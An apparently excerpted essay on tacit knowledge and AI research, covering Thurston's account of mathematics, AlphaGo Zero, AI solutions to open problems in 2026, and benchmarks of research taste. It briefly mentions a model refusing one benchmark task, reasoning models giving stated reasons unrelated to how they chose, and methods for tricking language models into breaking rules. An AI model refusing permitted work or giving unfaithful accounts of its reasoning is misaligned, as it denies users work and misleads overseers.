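AI systems that do research themselves could keep fuller records than people do. One commenter on the essay at the Cosmos Institute noted that such systems can easily log their failures if they have a reliable way to detect them. Another objected that the essay confuses tacit knowledge with the need to experiment, which would remain even with a perfect archive of past failures.

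Records can omit experts' reasons as well as their failures. A laboratory's files may show which design the engineers chose but not what they disliked about the others, or how someone cleaned the raw data but not why some readings looked wrong. Georgescu and Narayanamurti think people could write much of this down if they took the trouble. A model can sometimes infer the reason from many similar choices, as GPT-4o did with the teachers, but only if the records contain what the expert was responding to.

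Suppose 100 patients have identical charts, and a doctor admits 30 of them to hospital because of how they look when they walk in. A model trained on the charts and her decisions can learn that she admits 30 per cent of such patients, but it cannot tell which ones. If it sends all 100 home, it will agree with her about 70 of them and be wrong about the 30 she admitted. Another 10,000 charts would make the 30 per cent figure more precise without solving the problem. A photograph of each patient might solve it, and so might a note in the chart about what she noticed, if she could describe it.

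## Can explicit reasoning and search take the place of tacit knowledge?

A machine that never sees the doctor's patients might still make good decisions about them without having her judgement, for example by calculating risks from blood tests that she never ordered. Mathematics offers the best evidence on whether this can work for open questions, because machines answered a large number of them in 2026. Before then, many people had good reason to think that mathematics depended heavily on tacit knowledge.

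### Mathematics as shared know-how

In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), the geometer William Thurston described mathematics as know-how shared by a community. When he was a graduate student at Berkeley, people relied on many results that had no written source, and experts knew that some published theorems were false, so he asked around to find out which results to trust. He concluded that mathematical knowledge was "embedded in the minds and in the social fabric" of the people thinking about a topic, and that documents were secondary. He thought this was truer of geometry than of algebra, where papers came closer to capturing how people thought.

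Experts in the same subfield could often explain the proof of an important theorem to each other in minutes, using gestures, sketches and questions. The same proof would take an hour in a lecture, or fill a paper of 15 to 20 pages that colleagues needed hours or days to read. After proving that a large class of three-dimensional spaces have a certain geometric structure, Thurston tried to convey his way of thinking in notes he sent to about 1,200 people. The typical reply was that the notes were beautiful but that a seminar had spent three weeks working out the details of one section.

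*Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that Thurston was also defending himself. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had warned against speculative mathematics and used his work as an example. In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, they complained that he had steered the discussion away from the goal of putting proofs in the written record. One of Thurston's own examples supports both sides. He noted that experts quickly came to believe Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem because of its high-level ideas, long before anyone could check the details. The details contained a serious gap, which took Wiles about a year to repair with Richard Taylor's help. The experts were right that the approach would work, but their intuition had not shown them the gap.

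If Thurston's account is right, a famous open problem should be very hard for an outsider who has only the papers. The outsider lacks the mental pictures that specialists share, and would have trouble persuading anyone that a proof was correct. Thurston expected computer programs to help people write formal proofs before long, but at the time he considered such proofs "out of reach and mostly irrelevant". Formal proofs are now within reach, which has made search much easier to use in mathematics.

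### Intuition and search in AlphaGo Zero

Developers of a Go program can measure what search adds to learned intuition by turning the search off. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned entirely by playing against itself. The program's intuition is a neural network that takes in a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. The search explores sequences of moves, using the network to select which moves to explore and to evaluate the positions it reaches.

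At each step, the search chooses the move with the highest Q + U. Q is the average value of the positions it has reached through that move so far. U is a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the network's probability for the move and N is the number of times the search has already tried it. Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 0.6 and move B 0.1, and the positions they lead to look equally good. The search tries A first. After six tries, A's bonus is proportional to 0.6/7, or about 0.09, while B's is still proportional to 0.1, so the search switches to B. If B leads to better positions than A, its Q rises and the search keeps returning to it, so the program can come to favor a move that the network initially rated as less likely.

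Silver and colleagues rated both versions on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75 per cent of games. The network alone, always playing the move it gave the highest probability, scored 3,055. With search it scored 5,185. For comparison, the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015 scored 3,144, and the one that beat Lee Sedol scored 3,739. So intuition alone was nearly as strong as a program that had beaten a professional, and search made the system far stronger than any human player.

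The search depended on the network for its suggestions and evaluations, so the difference of 2,130 points can't be credited to search alone. After each round of games, the training program adjusted the network so that its first choice of move came closer to the move the search had preferred. The network learned to find by intuition moves that had previously taken calculation, and its better intuition then made the search stronger.

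Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict human experts' moves. It predicted them better than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught program, AlphaGo Zero, played much better. AlphaGo Zero also learned ladders late in its training, although human beginners learn these long capturing sequences early.

AlphaGo Zero helps to answer whether good records or reliable checking matters more. In Go, at least, reliable checking was enough. The program had no human records, but the rules determined the correct result at the end of every game.

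### What a checker is worth

Search depends heavily on a good checker. Suppose each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n, so the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 0.001, a single attempt will almost certainly fail, but the probability that at least one of 5,000 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.999^5000, or about 99.3 per cent. A perfect checker can then pick out the right answer.

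Suppose the checker accepts every right answer but also 1 per cent of the wrong ones. If one attempt in 1,000 is right, 5,000 attempts will produce about 5 right answers and about 50 wrong ones that pass the check, so an accepted answer is right only about 9 per cent of the time. Making more attempts doesn't raise that percentage, because it adds right and wrong answers in the same proportion. In general, if a fraction p of attempts are right and the checker accepts a fraction f of wrong answers, the chance that an accepted answer is right is p/(p + (1 − p)f).

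| Attempts that are right | Wrong answers that the checker accepts | Accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | None | 100% |
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 1% | 92% |

A system with poor intuition needs a nearly perfect checker because it proposes many bad ideas for each good one. A less accurate checker is enough when the system's intuition is good. This is one reason human experts, who propose far fewer bad ideas, do reasonably well in fields with unreliable tests.

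Assuming that attempts are independent is optimistic, because a model's attempts tend to resemble one another. If half the problems in a collection require an idea the model will never produce, the model will not solve them, whether it makes 5,000 attempts or five million.

### The open problems of 2026

Proof checkers now accept or reject formal proofs almost without error, and AI companies have used them on a large scale. djbinder (2026) writes in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that frontier AI systems have recently become superhuman at solving open mathematical problems. Within a few months, such systems, or people relying heavily on them, had solved dozens. Specialists with all the tacit knowledge the field could offer had also wanted to solve these problems.

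At the start of August, OpenAI published solutions to ten problems on which the main result had not advanced for at least a decade. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noticed that the company had not said how many problems it had tried without success, so its success rate could not be estimated. A much larger release on 6 October allowed a rough estimate. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model tried about 4,000 problems and obtained results on 372, or 9 per cent. It solved 63 per cent of the 372 completely and special cases of another 27 per cent. Of the results, 42 per cent came with full proofs in Lean, a language for formal proofs with its own checker. Within days OpenAI withdrew three of the proofs and repaired 14 others.

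One of the October papers proved that no zero of the Riemann zeta function has a real part above 7/8. The zeros determine how regularly prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis is the much stronger claim that all the nontrivial zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the hypothesis, working with internal versions of the company's Claude model.

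Leech and colleagues count only 78 counterexamples among the 372 results in the October release, or 21 per cent. A program can find a counterexample by generating candidates and testing them, with little idea of why one should work. Most of the other results proved or disproved a general statement by argument, and a general proof is much harder to reach by testing one case after another.

### The end of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

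The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is a useful case because two companies' models found it independently, and Anthropic described how its model did so. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of determining whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes a formula such as "(x or y or not z) and (not x or z or w)" true. Each bracket contains three variables, any of which may be negated. With n variables there are 2^n possible choices, or about 10^30 for 100 variables, so checking them all quickly becomes infeasible.

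In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi conjectured that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs exponential time, at least 2^(cn) for some constant c greater than zero. Researchers spent the next 27 years deriving consequences from this. For example, if the hypothesis were true, nobody could greatly improve on the obvious way of finding a group of k people in a large network who all know one another.

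OpenAI announced a refutation on 26 October 2026. Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that its algorithm takes roughly 2^(Cn log log n/√(log n)) time, where C is a constant. Dividing the exponent by n leaves C multiplied by the fraction (log log n)/√(log n). With logarithms to base 2, this fraction is 1 when n is 2^16, 0.75 when n is 2^64, and 0.5 when n is 2^256, a number with 78 digits. It falls towards zero, although very slowly, so for any value of c the algorithm takes less time than 2^(cn) once n is large enough. No value of c therefore makes the hypothesis true.

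The algorithm's superiority is evident only from the proof, and nobody could have discovered it by running the algorithm and timing it. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm tries every possibility unless the formula has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. He also compared OpenAI's formal statement in Lean with the claim in ordinary mathematics, and found that the Lean version correctly expressed the intended result with a slightly weaker bound.

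Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes the exponential time hypothesis with an algorithm that also counts how many choices make the formula true. An internal Claude research model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October with no human input, producing 14 million tokens (words or word fragments). Anthropic researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation, and the result has a formal proof in Lean. The paper's 92 references include work on satisfiability, on multidimensional arrays called tensors, and on octonions, an eight-dimensional number system.

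The refutation does not settle whether P equals NP, because the running time still grows faster than any fixed power of n. It also does not give a faster algorithm for the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Fortnow points out that the consequences researchers derived from the hypothesis may still be true, but they need other proofs.

### Search, or something like intuition?

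It is hard to believe that these systems make up for a lack of mathematical intuition with enormous amounts of trial and error, as a sceptic might argue, because random search would take too many attempts. Suppose a proof has 50 steps, and that at each step the rules permit ten moves, only one of which leads to the proof. A system that picks moves at random will need about 10^50 attempts on average. One that picks the right move 80 per cent of the time will need about 70,000, and one that picks it 90 per cent of the time will need about 190.

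A theorem can have more than one proof, and a system can often prove an intermediate result before moving on. But checking each step would not be enough to make a system that chose steps at random succeed, because a proof checker accepts every valid step, including those that don't help prove the theorem. For example, Turing's "footling" reasoner would pass every check without ever proving anything interesting.

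The October results also used surprisingly little computing. OpenAI said that almost all of them came from a single agent responding to a single prompt (Slashdot, *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock*, 2026). Leech and colleagues estimate that each result took very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens. At 100,000 tokens per attempt, even 20 million tokens would allow only 200 attempts, so the model must have been choosing promising directions far more often than it would by chance.

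One mathematician's reaction suggests what the model had learned. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer explains that mathematicians tend to have a few favourite tricks that they reuse. One of his is to replace a curved space with a certain object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave over long periods. He found this trick, along with the two papers that had used and extended it, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that he thought could hardly be further apart. The model could have read about the trick, but it also had to find where the trick applied, which Ryle's chess pupil could not do with his maxims.

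Still, readers of the finished proofs see only what worked. Perhaps the model tried Sauer's trick and many others on each problem before one succeeded. OpenAI released its prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten of the proofs, so outsiders can't tell how many ideas it usually discarded.

While the Riemann hypothesis was still open, an Anthropic employee who was not a mathematician asked Claude to try to prove it. Claude generated 650 ideas, none of which worked. Told to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which wrote hundreds of short programs and ran thousands of numerical checks against known zeros of the zeta function. This produced a new lower bound but not a proof. Numerical checks cannot prove such a result, but they eliminate many false ideas with little effort.

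Researchers could separate intuition from search in mathematics much as Silver and colleagues did in Go. They could give a model recently solved problems that it had not seen in training and ask it to name the most promising approach to each in one short answer, with no time to explore. Specialists from neighbouring fields could answer the same question. If the model picked the successful approach about as often as the specialists did, it would have acquired something very like their intuition.

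The number of attempts would also be informative. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.3, ten attempts will solve a problem 97 per cent of the time. If the probability is 0.001, ten attempts will solve it only 1 per cent of the time, and nearly all eventual successes will take more than ten attempts. A developer that recorded every attempt could plot the chance of success against the number of attempts for each problem.

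On present evidence, the systems seem to have acquired enough judgement to make search practical, and searching with a proof checker seems to make up for the judgement they lack. If developers also reward models for proofs that pass the checker, later versions will find by intuition some of what earlier ones found by search, as happened with AlphaGo Zero. That intuition may differ from a human mathematician's, just as AlphaGo Zero's differed from a human Go player's. A proof's correctness doesn't depend on whether the system used search or intuition, so a mathematician who wants only the answer doesn't need to know which it used.

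### Is mathematics a closed domain?

Collins accepts that machines can make discoveries in closed domains, among which he includes mathematics. On this view, we can learn little from the results of 2026 about sciences in which people must first agree on what counts as a result.

Mathematics is less closed than Go because mathematicians, unlike Go players, introduce new objects all the time, and a proof may depend on a definition that appears nowhere in the question. Thurston listed seven ways of thinking about the derivative, a concept from introductory calculus, then skipped to number 37 and saw no reason for the list ever to end. His account of how mathematicians learn from one another closely resembles Collins's account of physicists. If Collins is right that such communities hold knowledge that texts leave out, mathematics should have been hard for a machine trained mostly on texts.

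The closed part of mathematics is the test of a finished proof. Mathematicians had to agree on what counts as a valid step, so this test came from a community, as Collins could point out. But once people had written the rules into a proof checker, a machine could satisfy them without having lived among mathematicians.

If a reliable test is what makes a domain closed, Collins may have conceded more than he intended. The concession would cover a computer program that comes with a complete set of tests, or a circuit that engineers can simulate accurately. It would not depend on how far experts agree, the criterion he uses to identify hypernormal sciences. In 1980 Thurston explained his work on three-dimensional spaces at a workshop attended by several groups of mathematicians. He could explain some parts to topologists in two minutes, while analysts needed an hour's lecture before they began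 to understand them, and the reverse was true of other parts. Both groups could still have used the same proof checker.

Collins's reply does hold against anyone who expects these results to carry over to every science. A program can't test a biologist's thousand ideas about a disease overnight, because each test may take months and still give a misleading result.

### Proofs ahead of understanding

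Thurston would probably have raised a different objection. He thought that mathematicians produce human understanding, and that theorems are only part of it. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a huge computer calculation to prove that four colours are enough for any map. Thurston thought the resulting controversy arose because people wanted to understand why the theorem was true, and had little to do with doubts about the proof.

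The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis raised the same issue. Hexagon, the site that published Anthropic's paper, labels the paper as primarily AI-generated text, with human understanding of "some parts". But within days Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each written a simpler proof that gave up some of the algorithm's speed to make the argument clearer, and Fortnow recommends starting with O'Donnell's. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) expects that mathematicians who understood the "clever new ideas" in the October papers could use them to do many new things. If he is right, the proofs contain more than long calculations, and people can learn from them.

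Machines could also weaken the communities that hold this understanding. After Thurston proved several striking theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, people began advising students to avoid the subject because he was "cleaning it out". He believed many approachable questions remained, but people left the field, partly because his papers were hard for newcomers to follow and partly because they wanted understanding and credit of their own. By 1994, he thought few mathematicians knew the subject as well as people had at its height.

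Willison (2026) quotes the mathematician Terence Tao warning that good open problems are being mined "in a non-renewable fashion", and that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can set off a rush to solve it with AI. Mathematicians may respond by keeping promising directions to themselves. Models would then have less new human work to learn from, and students would have fewer people to learn from.

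### Questions precise enough to check

A proof checker can't begin until someone has stated the question exactly. Left to Solve, a project that invites people to set their AI agents to work on open problems, lists 57,410 problems but has formal statements in Lean for only 1,939, about 3 per cent. AI can help translate the others, but someone still has to confirm that each translation means what mathematicians intended.

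A small translation error can make a hard problem trivial. The twin prime conjecture says that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by two. If a translator left out "infinitely many", the example of 3 and 5 would be enough to prove the formal version, and the checker would correctly accept a proof of the wrong statement. According to Leech and colleagues, four days after OpenAI's October release nobody had yet confirmed that its formal statements matched the original problems. The match is easy to confirm for some results. The formal statement about the zeta function is nine lines long and uses a standard definition, so it leaves little room for error.

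Sometimes the original question is unclear. Paul Erdős stated some of his problems ambiguously, and Quanta Magazine (2026) describes how the mathematician Thomas Bloom worked out the most sensible version of each while compiling them on a website. Bloom needed to know what Erdős probably had in mind and which version would be interesting, and a proof checker could not have assessed whether he chose well.

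Mathematicians also begin with questions too vague to have a provable answer, such as how best to think about three-dimensional spaces. Thurston spent years building an intuition for these spaces before he could turn that question into a precise conjecture about their geometry. A machine might do the same, but it would need judgement about which questions are worth asking, and a record of proving other people's conjectures is only indirect evidence of that judgement.

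Outside mathematics, making a question precise can decide the point in dispute. Suppose a government asks an AI system for the lockdown policy that minimises deaths plus x times the number of school days lost. Once the government has chosen x and a model of how the disease spreads, the system can search millions of policies and find the best one by that measure. But someone who thinks x is wrong will have no reason to accept the answer, even if the calculation is perfect.

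## Can AI judge which ideas and experiments are worth trying?

Mathematicians can let a machine try thousands of approaches because checking a formal proof takes very little time or money. In most sciences an attempt takes money or months, so researchers can test only a few of their ideas and must pick them before knowing which will work. Research taste is judgement about which problems to pursue, which experiments to run and what their results mean.

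People often cite judging which ideas are worth trying as the prime example of tacit knowledge in science, because researchers rely on this judgment constantly and can seldom give rules for it. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) says that even experts need substantial experience to learn to predict how likely an idea is to succeed. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) adds that researchers often understand why a method worked only after they have seen the results. If so, a published paper's explanation of why a method works may not be the reasoning that led anyone to try it.

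A machine could be good at one part of research taste and bad at another, partly because some choices get feedback much sooner than others. A researcher may learn within an hour whether an experiment on a computer improved a score, but she may need years to learn whether the problem was worth choosing. AI research is a convenient field for testing taste because its experiments run on computers, and the same program can run them for both people and models.

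### Eight problems and forty hours

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests how well models design experiments and interpret the results when someone else has chosen the problem. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the eight tasks secret so that no model can train on them, but they published a similar one that they had not used. In it, a researcher must select 500 million tokens of training text from about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web pages in nine languages. A fixed program trains a small language model on the selection, and the score depends on how well that model predicts good-quality text in each language, with all nine weighted equally.

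The pool contains about 1.5 billion tokens of Chinese but only 12 million of Zulu. An equal share for each language would be about 55.5 million tokens, so the small model would have to train on every Zulu page between four and five times. Perhaps that much repetition is wasteful and some of Zulu's share should go to Basque. The researcher must also decide which pages are junk and whether the order of the text matters. Nobody can look up the answers, and the researcher has time to try only some of the possibilities.

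In the benchmark, the model under test, called the Researcher, describes experiments in words but cannot run them. In every run, a second model, Anthropic's Opus 4.8, acts as the Coder. It writes the programs, runs them on a single H100, a chip for training neural networks, and reports what happened. This separation prevents a model from doing well just because it writes better code. Other models check the messages in both directions, partly so that the Researcher doesn't leave research decisions to the Coder.

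Each run ends after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours in total, whichever comes first. Thinking doesn't count toward the chip time. The Researcher can see how each attempt scores on one set of data, but its final result comes from a second set it never sees.

For comparison, Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid each expert to read about the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours before starting. The experts worked through the same Coder, which was not told whether its Researcher was a person, and they could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the expert baseline. Jaffe and Sherburn then tested 20 models released between 2023 and 2026, running each model six times per task.

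### The compute multiplier

Jaffe and Sherburn measure taste by how much computing a researcher saves:

compute multiplier = GPU hours the expert needs to reach a score ÷ GPU hours the model needs to reach it

The multiplier is the number of GPU hours (hours of chip time) the expert needed to reach a given score, divided by the number the model needed. The score used is the worse of their two final scores. Suppose the expert finishes with a certain score after 40 hours, and the model reaches that score after 20. The multiplier is 40/20 = 2. If the model does worse, finishing after 40 hours with a score the expert had reached after 10, the multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25. Jaffe and Sherburn combine results with a geometric mean, so a 4 on one task and a 0.25 on another average to 1.

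Each run used one chip and performed one experiment at a time, so a multiplier of 2 means reaching the same score in half the time on the same hardware. It does not mean that half the hardware would be enough, because a researcher learns something between experiments.

The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, had a compute multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide because there were only eight tasks and a model's multiplier often varied greatly between them. Opus 5.5's runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts' runs. Fable 5.1, also from Anthropic, scored 1.68 on the seven tasks it did not refuse, but its interval was 0.76 to 3.81, so it may not have been better than the experts. OpenAI's older model o1 scored 0.07, which means the experts could match its 40 hours of work in less than three.

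Among the leading models of their time, the multiplier has doubled about every 3.0 months since December 2025 (interval 1.7 to 5.0 months), a rate of sixteenfold per year. Before that, it doubled every 14 months.

Jaffe and Sherburn also rescaled each run's final score, regardless of how much chip time the run had used, so that a deliberately weak solution got 0 and the expert baseline got 1. By this measure, models' scores have doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, with no sign of acceleration.

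The multiplier and the final score can change by very different amounts because scores tend to rise fast at first and then slowly. Suppose an expert reaches 0.9 after 20 hours and 1.0 after 40. A model that finishes at 0.9 has a multiplier of 20/40 = 0.5. If its successor finishes at 1.0, the multiplier doubles, although the score is only 11 per cent higher. A company paying for chips has good reason to care about the multiplier, but someone hoping for an answer that nobody has yet reached should care more about the final score.

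### How the models went about it

Jaffe and Sherburn checked whether any of this success came from new ideas. They had Fable 5.0 search the literature and sort 540 of the models' chosen solutions by how much they added to published methods. Many followed a known recipe or combined known components, and a few changed a component's structure. None contained a component new to the literature, nor did any of about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs.

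The experts invented nothing either. Of their solutions, 20 per cent followed a known recipe, 72 per cent combined known components and 8 per cent modified a known component. Trying to invent something may not be worthwhile with forty hours on one chip. The benchmark is good evidence that the best models can choose well among variations on existing methods, but it can't show whether they would come up with a new method when nothing else would work.

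The models were worse than the experts at judging whether an improvement was due to chance. The strongest experts began by measuring how much the score varied by chance from run to run, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. If identical runs differ by 0.02, a gain of 0.01 may be luck. But checking for this is hardly tacit knowledge, since statistics courses teach it and a user could add it to the model's instructions in one sentence.

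Explicit reasoning may make up for some lack of taste. Jaffe and Sherburn modified the set-up for Opus 5.0 so that it had to keep working between experiments until it had produced 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. The model often wrote numerical predictions before seeing a result and listed conditions for stopping an experiment early. They estimate that the change made the model 1.38 times as efficient, but the interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no gain.

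Models seemed to do much worse when they couldn't see a score, as one would expect, since any kind of search depends on a way to check results. In altered versions of four tasks, the Researcher knew that a hidden score existed but not how the Coder calculated it. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With four tasks, neither fall is statistically significant. The comparison also puts the models at a disadvantage, because the experts could see the score.

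Both models responded by making their own tests. Opus 5.0 often guessed what the hidden data would be like and looked for similar public data. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of the training data, and scores on that part often predicted the real score poorly. Deciding how to measure progress is also part of research taste, but most of the benchmark provides the measure for the researcher.

### Ninety thousand proposals

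Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) reached a much less favorable conclusion in *IdeaTaste*. They had six language models write research proposals based on the literature up to the end of 2025 in four areas of computer science: machine learning systems, code generation, world models (networks that predict how an environment will change) and automated research. They then compared more than 90,000 proposals with about 11,600 papers that researchers in those areas published between January and August 2026.

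They measured agreement on citations by dividing the number of sources that two documents share by the number of distinct sources they cite between them. For example, if a paper cites 30 sources, a proposal cites 20, and 10 are the same, the overlap is 10/40, or 25 per cent. They compared each document with its closest match in the other group.

To compare ideas, they had a language model summarise each document under five headings: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. Another model judged whether a paper and a similar proposal agreed under each heading. They weighted each heading by −log₂ p, where p is the share of human papers that agree with another human paper under that heading, so rarer agreements counted for more. The weight is 1 when half the papers agree and 4 when one in 16 does.

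The human level is the score that the 2026 papers get when compared with one another, which on ideas was 10.5 to 13.9 per cent. The proposals reached about 26 per cent of the human level on citations and 18 per cent on ideas. So researchers seldom had the same idea as their colleagues, and the models' ideas matched a researcher's far less often.

Zhong and colleagues tried to close the gap by assigning topics, supplying a map of the most common tasks and methods in the area, and letting agents read other agents' proposals. None of this came close to working, and neither did having two of the models write up to 17 times as many proposals.

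The models agreed with researchers much more often about problems than about approaches, and Zhong and colleagues conclude that the models' main weakness is turning a problem into a concrete plan. But human papers also agree with one another less about approaches. Among papers on machine learning systems, 28 per cent shared a problem with another paper and 4 per cent shared an approach. Meta's Llama 4 Scout reached roughly a third of the human level of agreement in every category, so a particular weakness in approaches is clearer for some models than for others.

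Eleven reviewers also assessed 96 proposals and 96 of the 2026 papers without being told which were which. On a scale from 0 to 100, the proposals scored close to the papers for presentation (58 against 63) but well below them for expected success (50 against 71). Proposals that resembled no human paper did worst, at 47. Zhong and colleagues infer that these were weak ideas rather than opportunities researchers had overlooked.

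The blinding did not work well. Reviewers labelled the proposals as AI-generated 86 per cent of the time, so a low opinion of AI could have affected their scores. They also applied the label to the 2026 papers 39 per cent of the time, and some of those papers may have been partly the work of AI. The papers and proposals also differed in that people usually write a paper after getting something to work, whereas nobody had tried the proposals.

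### Why the two benchmarks disagree

| | Jaffe and Sherburn | Zhong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the model does | Directs a series of experiments on a set problem | Writes a research proposal |
| Feedback | A score after each successful experiment | None |
| Models | 20, including the strongest on the market | Six, mostly light and cheap |
| Standard of success | Measured results | Agreement with later papers, and reviewers' ratings |
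| Main result | Best model 2.3 times as efficient as the experts | 18 per cent of the human level on ideas |

Feedback probably explains much of the difference. A Researcher with a poor first idea finds out and tries something else, so its final score reflects its ability to learn from results as well as its hunches. An agent writing a proposal has no results to learn from and must rely on its hunches alone. Jaffe and Sherburn could separate the effect of hunches from that of learning by comparing the first solution in each run with the experts' first solutions.

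The choice of models matters as well. Weaker models also did badly at directing experiments, and nobody knows how well Opus 5.5 would write the proposals. It might write better ones without agreeing with researchers more often, because among the six models Zhong and colleagues tested, the better ones did not agree with them more often.

### Should a model want what researchers want?

Human choices can arguably serve as the standard, because a research community knows things that its papers omit. Collins would expect an agent with only the papers to miss where the community's conversation was heading. If a system's proposals have nothing in common with what informed people choose to do, those people may well have seen a problem that the system missed.

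But the researchers also had the advantage of working in 2026, which has little to do with taste. Two of them might publish similar papers that spring because both were responding to the same new model or result. An agent confined to the literature of 2025 could not have known about that model or result.

The more serious difficulty is that the model that agreed most with human ideas did not produce the best proposals. Llama 4 Scout, the oldest of the six models, matched the most human ideas but got the lowest overall rating from the reviewers, 23 out of 100. The highest-rated model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, matched some of the fewest and scored 47, just below the human papers' 49. These ratings are rough, since each model contributed only 16 proposals, but if agreement measured taste, we would expect the opposite pattern. Similarly, in Go, the network that best predicted experts' moves was not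 the one that played best.

One of the examples shows why agreement with a published paper is weak evidence of a proposal's quality. Some language models use only a few of their component networks for each word, and lose time fetching components from slower memory. ReMoE, a 2026 paper, retrained the part that selects components so that it favoured recently used ones. The model Qwen3.8-27B instead proposed leaving the network unchanged and predicting which components it would need next. Both ideas are sensible. The proposal is marked down for differing from ReMoE, but only an experiment could show which works better.

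Agreement with human papers therefore seems to measure how well a system anticipates a research community more than how good its judgement is. An original idea will score badly by this standard even if it is excellent. Measured results are a better standard, but getting them usually takes too much work. In a project that Wen and colleagues drew on, expert researchers spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each of 35 ideas. At that rate, 90,000 proposals would take more than 4,600 years of full-time work.

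### Predicting which idea will work

The reviewers in Zhong and colleagues' study had to predict success without any experiments, and researchers may not be good at this. Wen and colleagues collected pairs of methods that AI researchers had already compared, such as two ways of tricking a language model into breaking its rules. They removed the results and asked which method had won on more of the tests. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 further on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs and gave it a tool for searching older papers. Each pair in the main test included at least one idea published after GPT-4.1's original training data ended.

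They also recruited 25 experts in language processing, who worked in groups of five on 45 pairs from their own specialisms. The groups' majority votes were right 48.9 per cent of the time, no better than chance, while the system was right 64.4 per cent of the time. Even the best expert on each topic, picked after the results were in, was right only 60 per cent of the time.

Those figures mean the system got 29 of the 45 pairs right, the majority votes 22 and the best experts 27. The margin of error on the system's score is about 14 percentage points either way, so this comparison alone is weak evidence. The system scored 77 per cent on all 1,585 test pairs, which is much stronger evidence that it had learned something, although no experts attempted the full set. On 33 pairs involving unpublished ideas, it was right 63.6 per cent of the time, which is encouraging but could be luck.

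Superficial clues can't account for most of the system's success. Wen and colleagues added the names of famous laboratories to the descriptions of losing ideas, and this did not mislead it. They then tested 289 other features, such as how specialised an idea sounded. On average, the system was right 81 per cent of the time when the winning idea had more of the feature and 69 per cent when it did not, so it relied a little on such clues or on something that goes with them.

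GPT-4.1 learned this skill from outcomes alone, but not from examples of reasoning. Before the extra training, it did little better than chance. Training on outcomes raised its score to 77 per cent. When Wen and colleagues instead trained it to write out its reasoning before answering, using examples of its own reasoning that had led to right answers, it scored 48 per cent. They suspect that the examples were poor, since a model that is guessing will sometimes reach the right answer for bad reasons.

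Mule and colleagues got similar results from much smaller models. They took 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards, which rank methods by their scores on a shared test, and trained a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters. It chose the higher-scoring idea 77.1 per cent of the time, compared with 61.1 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5, which had no special training for the task. An answer counted only if the model chose correctly with the two ideas in either order, so random guessing would score 25 per cent. However, most of the test ideas came from the same years as the training ideas, so this was less of a forecast than Wen and colleagues' test.

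When Mule and colleagues rewarded the model for reasoning its way to the right answer, it scored about 71 per cent, but some of its reasons were worthless. One version began to prefer ideas because they were "more recent", although the descriptions contained no dates. Another stopped giving reasons partway through training and still did well. This resembles the case of Polanyi's students of X-rays. The model can pick the better idea, but the reasons it gives may have little to do with how it chose.

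Readers can't check the reasoning, so it is important to know where the skill stops working. The best of these small models scored 67.5 per cent on the pairs that Wen and colleagues collected. On tasks outside language processing, such as predicting the properties of molecules, the better versions scored 46 to 49 per cent. A model that guessed at random but kept its guess when the order changed would average 50 per cent. So there is little sign that a feel for language research carried over to other fields.

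General models have also become better at predicting experimental results. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their benchmark, given the earlier results in the same run. The best models have closed about half the gap in accuracy between repeating the last score and the best forecast that chance variation would allow. Predicting a result can make it unnecessary to run the experiment, and this ability is much of what people mean by taste.

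### Choosing the problem

None of the evidence so far shows that a model can tell which problems are worth solving. Jaffe and Sherburn supplied the problems, and Wen and colleagues compared only methods that someone had already thought worth trying.

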